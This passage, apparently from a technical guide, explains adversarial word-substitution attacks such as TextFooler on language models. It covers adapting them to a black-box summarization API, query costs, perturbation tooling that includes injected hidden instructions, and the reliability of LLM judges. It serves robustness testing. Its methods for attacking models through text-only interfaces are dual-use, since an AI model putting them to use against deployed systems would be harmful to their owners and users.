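Separating an attack into parts also allows fair comparisons. In one, Morris and colleagues traced TextFooler's apparent lead over the genetic attack to looser constraints. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes a more severe case, in which a 2019 paper claimed that its search was better than the genetic attack's but set none of the limits that the genetic attack uses to preserve meaning.

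Yoo and colleagues call the set of altered texts that an attack may use its search space:

S(x) = {T(x) : Cⱼ(x, T(x)) is true for every j}

Here T is a transformation and each Cⱼ is a constraint. Loosening a constraint enlarges the space, so any search becomes more likely to find a text that fools the model. To separate the two effects, Yoo and colleagues ran the same searches in three spaces, each with its own source of replacement words and its own constraints. These are the success rates against BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets:

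| Search method | Adjusted embedding | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Words ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Beam search | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

Beam search continues from the eight best altered texts at each step, while particle swarm optimization moves 60 altered texts towards the best versions found so far.

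TextFooler's search method succeeded 34%, 54% or 92% of the time, depending on the search space. Within any one search space, switching search methods changed the success rate by at most 24 percentage points, and particle swarm search needed over 100 times as many queries as TextFooler's method.

Random order did almost as well as ranking in two of the three spaces. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler was far weaker when it chose words at random, but they held the share of changed words fixed, whereas Yoo and colleagues let the random search continue through the whole text. With the adjusted embedding, the random search changed 8.2% of the words, compared with 6.9% for the ranked search. Ranking therefore often helps more to limit how much of the text is changed than to find a change that works, although with HowNet it also raised the success rate by 20 points.

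### Moving TextFooler to summarization

Suppose a tester wants to use TextFooler on a chat model that summarizes news articles. The model's owner offers it only through a paid interface that accepts and returns text. Each of the four parts runs into a problem.

The goal function is the first part to fail, because a summary has no label to change. Roth and colleagues found no standard goal for attacks on models that turn one text into another. TextAttack's ready-made goals compare words, which is a poor guide to meaning. If a summary changes from "The plant will shut in May" to "A factory closes this spring", the attack counts as a success because the two share no words, although both may be correct. If it changes instead to "The plant will not shut in May", the attack counts as a failure because every original word is still there, although the meaning is reversed.

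*Adversarial Gain* (2018) makes the same objection to an earlier attack on summarization. It proposes representing the meaning of inputs and outputs numerically, then judging how much the output changes relative to the input. This allows a summary to change a lot if the article did, but someone still has to decide how much change is too much.

A tester can also check one feature of the summary. *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024) measures how often the opening sentences of a document still appear in its summary. When the researchers replaced characters in some words with look-alikes, that rate fell to 36.6% for GPT-3.5, 32.9% for Gemini and 64.7% for Claude. A program can check this through a text-only interface, but a summary that leaves out the opening sentences is not necessarily bad.

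**The search method** fails because the interface returns no confidence scores. Older attacks that need only the answer make many changes at once until the answer flips, then undo as many as they can, which takes many queries. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) instead prompts the model for several guesses at the label, then for a rating of its confidence in each guess on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest". Each guess adds points to its label, with more points for higher confidence, and the label's share of all the points serves as its probability. The program keeps a synonym if it lowers the current label's share. On two open models, this attack succeeded more often than the best earlier attack of its kind and needed fewer queries.

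Formento and colleagues tested only classification, and their method needs a fixed set of labels to which it can assign the guesses. For summaries, the tester could instead treat a word as important if deleting it changes the summary a lot. But any flaw in the tester's measure of difference would then also misdirect the search, and ordinary variation between runs would add noise.

*Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (2023) replaces the word that receives the most attention while the model writes its summary, and uses gradients to choose the replacement. Attention scores and gradients come from inside the model, so a tester with a text-only interface can't use them.

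The transformation works on English articles, though with known faults, but its word embedding and part-of-speech tagger do not cover other languages. Simple character changes are easier to apply to other languages. In *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025), changing "słaba" ("poor") to "sła6a" in a Polish product review changed a model's prediction. Replacing words with synonyms is harder because Polish words change their endings, so a replacement has to fit the sentence's grammar as well as its meaning.

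The constraints would still run on longer texts, but their thresholds may no longer be suitable. Morris and colleagues chose their stricter similarity limits by asking people about film and business reviews, which average between 20 and 215 words. In a long article, changing one word barely affects the similarity score for the whole text, even if the change reverses the main point.

The right limit also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues give the example of replacing "kid" with "girl". This rarely matters when a model judges whether a review is positive, but it can change the answer in an entailment test, since "a kid with red hat is running" supports "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running". Summarizing news is closer to entailment, because a good summary should repeat the article's facts, including any that the swap changed.

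### The bill for 1,000 articles

TextFooler also sends a large number of queries. From the averages that Jin and colleagues report for BERT, 1,000 texts would require:

- 166,000 queries for single-sentence film reviews
- 827,000 for Yelp reviews
- 1.1 million for full-length film reviews
- 4.4 million for the fake-news set, whose articles average 885 words.

The fake-news set is the closest to the articles in this example. Each query resends nearly the whole article, so the tester would submit about 3.9 billion words (4.4 million × 885). At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, with four tokens to every three words, this input would cost about $5,200. The summaries would cost extra. If each summary took one second and the program requested them one at a time, the test would run for 51 days.

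The true number could be higher, because these averages come from attacks that usually stopped early, when the label flipped. If no change meets the goal, the search continues to the end of the article. For an 885-word article in which half the words are stop words and each of the others has 50 candidates, the maximum is about 23,000 queries (1 + 885 + 50 × 442).

A tester who doesn't search for adversarial changes needs far fewer queries. Summarizing 1,000 articles and ten altered versions of each takes only 11,000 queries. This gives an estimate of how the model handles typical changes, but little information about the worst case.

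### What engineering can fix

Better engineering can remove many of these obstacles. The tester can reduce the number of queries, find a substitute for the missing confidence scores, and obtain synonyms and taggers for another language. Other obstacles require a decision about the task:

| Part | What engineering can provide | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | A program that compares two summaries | Which differences are errors |
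| Constraints | A similarity score for longer texts or other languages | Which changes leave the correct summary the same |
| Transformation | Synonyms, typos and paraphrases | Which changes are realistic for these articles |
| Search method | Fewer queries and a replacement for confidence scores | Whether the worst case or the typical case matters |

No program can make the decisions in the right-hand column for every task, because they differ between tasks. In some fairness tests, for example, the correct output changes with the person described. Someone also has to check whether the program applies these decisions correctly.

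In *SciTrust 2.0*, Herron, Yin and Wang (2025) dealt with both kinds of obstacle when they tested seven models on scientific questions. For multiple-choice questions, they used TextAttack to run TextFooler and two other attacks on Llama 2 7B, then gave the altered questions to the seven models. They therefore didn't need confidence scores from the commercial models and made few paid queries. This worked because a multiple-choice question has one correct option, and a valid change to the question doesn't alter which option is correct.

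For open-ended questions, GPT-4o wrote the perturbations. The models' answers were scored by word overlap with a reference answer, by similarity measures such as BERTScore, and by GPT-4o acting as a judge. These measures gave conflicting results even on unaltered questions. In computer science, OpenAI's o4-mini ranked fourth of the seven models by word overlap, sixth by BERTScore and first according to the judge.

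Character changes did the most damage as measured by word overlap and similarity, but the judge's scores were more mixed. Herron and colleagues had also used GPT-4o to write the questions and reference answers, so the judge may have favoured answers that resembled its own. How robust a model appears on open-ended questions can therefore depend on the measure the tester chooses.

### One definition for each change

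When each team writes its own program to alter text, a difference between two studies of "typos" may come from the programs rather than the models. With IBM's *perturber*, released in October 2026, different studies can apply exactly the same change.

The tester supplies a text, the name of a perturbation, its settings and a seed (a number that fixes the random choices). The program makes that one change and returns the new text. The same request always gives the same result if the change follows fixed rules, but the result can vary if a language model writes the change.

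To combine perturbations, the tester applies them one after another, and the order can change the result. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", but removing the space first gives "Helloworld". Two studies that list the same perturbations in a different order may therefore test different texts.

*perturber* standardises only the transformation of the text, because it doesn't run the tested model or score its answers. Some transformations in its catalogue apply only to English, such as dropping the apostrophe from "don't" or changing American spellings to British ones.

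A Llama 3.3 70B judge compared 313 pairs of original and altered texts to check whether the perturbations preserved meaning. It rated the meaning as unchanged in 100% of pairs with formatting changes, such as extra spaces or line breaks, and 74% of pairs with word-level changes. For perturbations meant to change the content, such as adding hidden instructions, the average was 15%, so the judge was not approving every pair.

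These scores are only a rough guide, because all the pairs came from six original texts. The 0.74 also combines 15 kinds of change, from British spelling to typos, and some may be much safer than others. At least one verdict looks wrong. The judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is almost certainly a different question.

A score of 1.00 also doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. Line breaks rarely matter in a news article, but they can change what a computer program does. A tester can save work by starting with the highest-scoring changes, but still has to consider whether they preserve the correct answer for the task.

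### Can a model write and check the tests?

Language models could do much of the remaining work. They can write paraphrases in many languages and compare two summaries without relying on shared words. Their usefulness depends on how often people agree with their results.

People and models may disagree about which texts are still readable. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), people compared prompts containing artificial typos with the originals and found that the core content survived in 88.3% of prompts at a severity of 0.1, 76.7% at 0.4 and 63.3% at 0.7. By contrast, the GPT-5 judge in *Brittlebench* passed 99.8% of altered questions, although the typos there were heavy. The two studies used different typo programs and questions, so the rates are not directly comparable. But a strong model can probably reconstruct words that many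 readers cannot, and as a judge it would then approve tests that people would reject.

High agreement can also be misleading when almost every text passes. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person each pass 95% of texts and agree on 94% of them. They would agree on 90.5% by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa is only (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. For the paraphrases in *Brittlebench*, the weighted kappa between a GPT-4o judge and the average human rating, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.678. That is fairly good agreement, but GPT-4o had also written the paraphrases it was judging.

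*DecisionRobust* (2026) uses models only for a first check. Two models answer each altered question without seeing the correct answer, and both must get it right. After a further selection step, people review every remaining altered text. The first check removes many questions whose answer has changed, but it also discards valid questions that the models get wrong, so the finished test may be too easy. The check also requires a known answer, which summaries don't have.

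Model judges do best when the categories are clear. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a GPT-5.6 Sol judge sorted answers into three categories and agreed with people on 90% to 93% of them, with a kappa of at least 0.81. Judging how similar several answers are in meaning is harder, and closer to what a test of summaries needs. On that task, the judge in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) matched experts' scores exactly in 66% of cases and came within one point in 91%.

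Agreement can be much lower when the judge has to rate quality. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used three model judges to score legal reasoning. The judges all ranked the tested settings in the same order, but their scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score, partly because people hardly agreed with each other about how comprehensive an answer was. Still, the result shows that agreement among several models can't be used in place of agreement with people.

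For summaries, a judge's measured accuracy depends on which people the tester compares it with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowd workers. The crowd workers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random, yet the experts' ratings predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the judge did. Making the judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. The two groups apparently valued different things, so a tester has to choose which group's ratings to use as the standard before measuring a judge's accuracy.

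### How a search exploits a judge's mistakes

Even a good judge can distort a failure rate. Let t be the true share of tests in which the output changes wrongly, m the share of these that the judge misses, and f the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. The reported failure rate is then:

r = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

If the true failure rate t is 5%, and the judge misses 8% of failures (m) and wrongly flags 8% of acceptable outputs (f), the reported failure rate r is 0.05 × 0.92 + 0.95 × 0.08, or about 12%. That is more than double the true rate, and about 62% of the reported failures would be false alarms. A tester who has estimated m and f from a sample labelled by people can correct the reported rate with t = (r − f)/(1 − m − f).

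A search makes this problem much worse because it stops as soon as the judge reports a failure. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable summaries and the search tries 100 altered versions of an article, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the errors are independent. TextFooler would need thousands of queries for a long article, so a false alarm is almost certain unless the search finds a real failure first. A search that stops at a false alarm has found a weakness in the judge instead of the summarizer.

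People therefore need to read some of the results, but not all of them. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) checked a sample of 381 from 38,692 altered programming tasks, enough for a margin of error of five percentage points. Most of the changes preserved the meaning, but the more aggressive methods from one toolkit, OpenAttack, sometimes altered it. A sample of similar size from the summarizer's reported failures would show how many were real, if the readers first agreed on what counts as an error in a summary.
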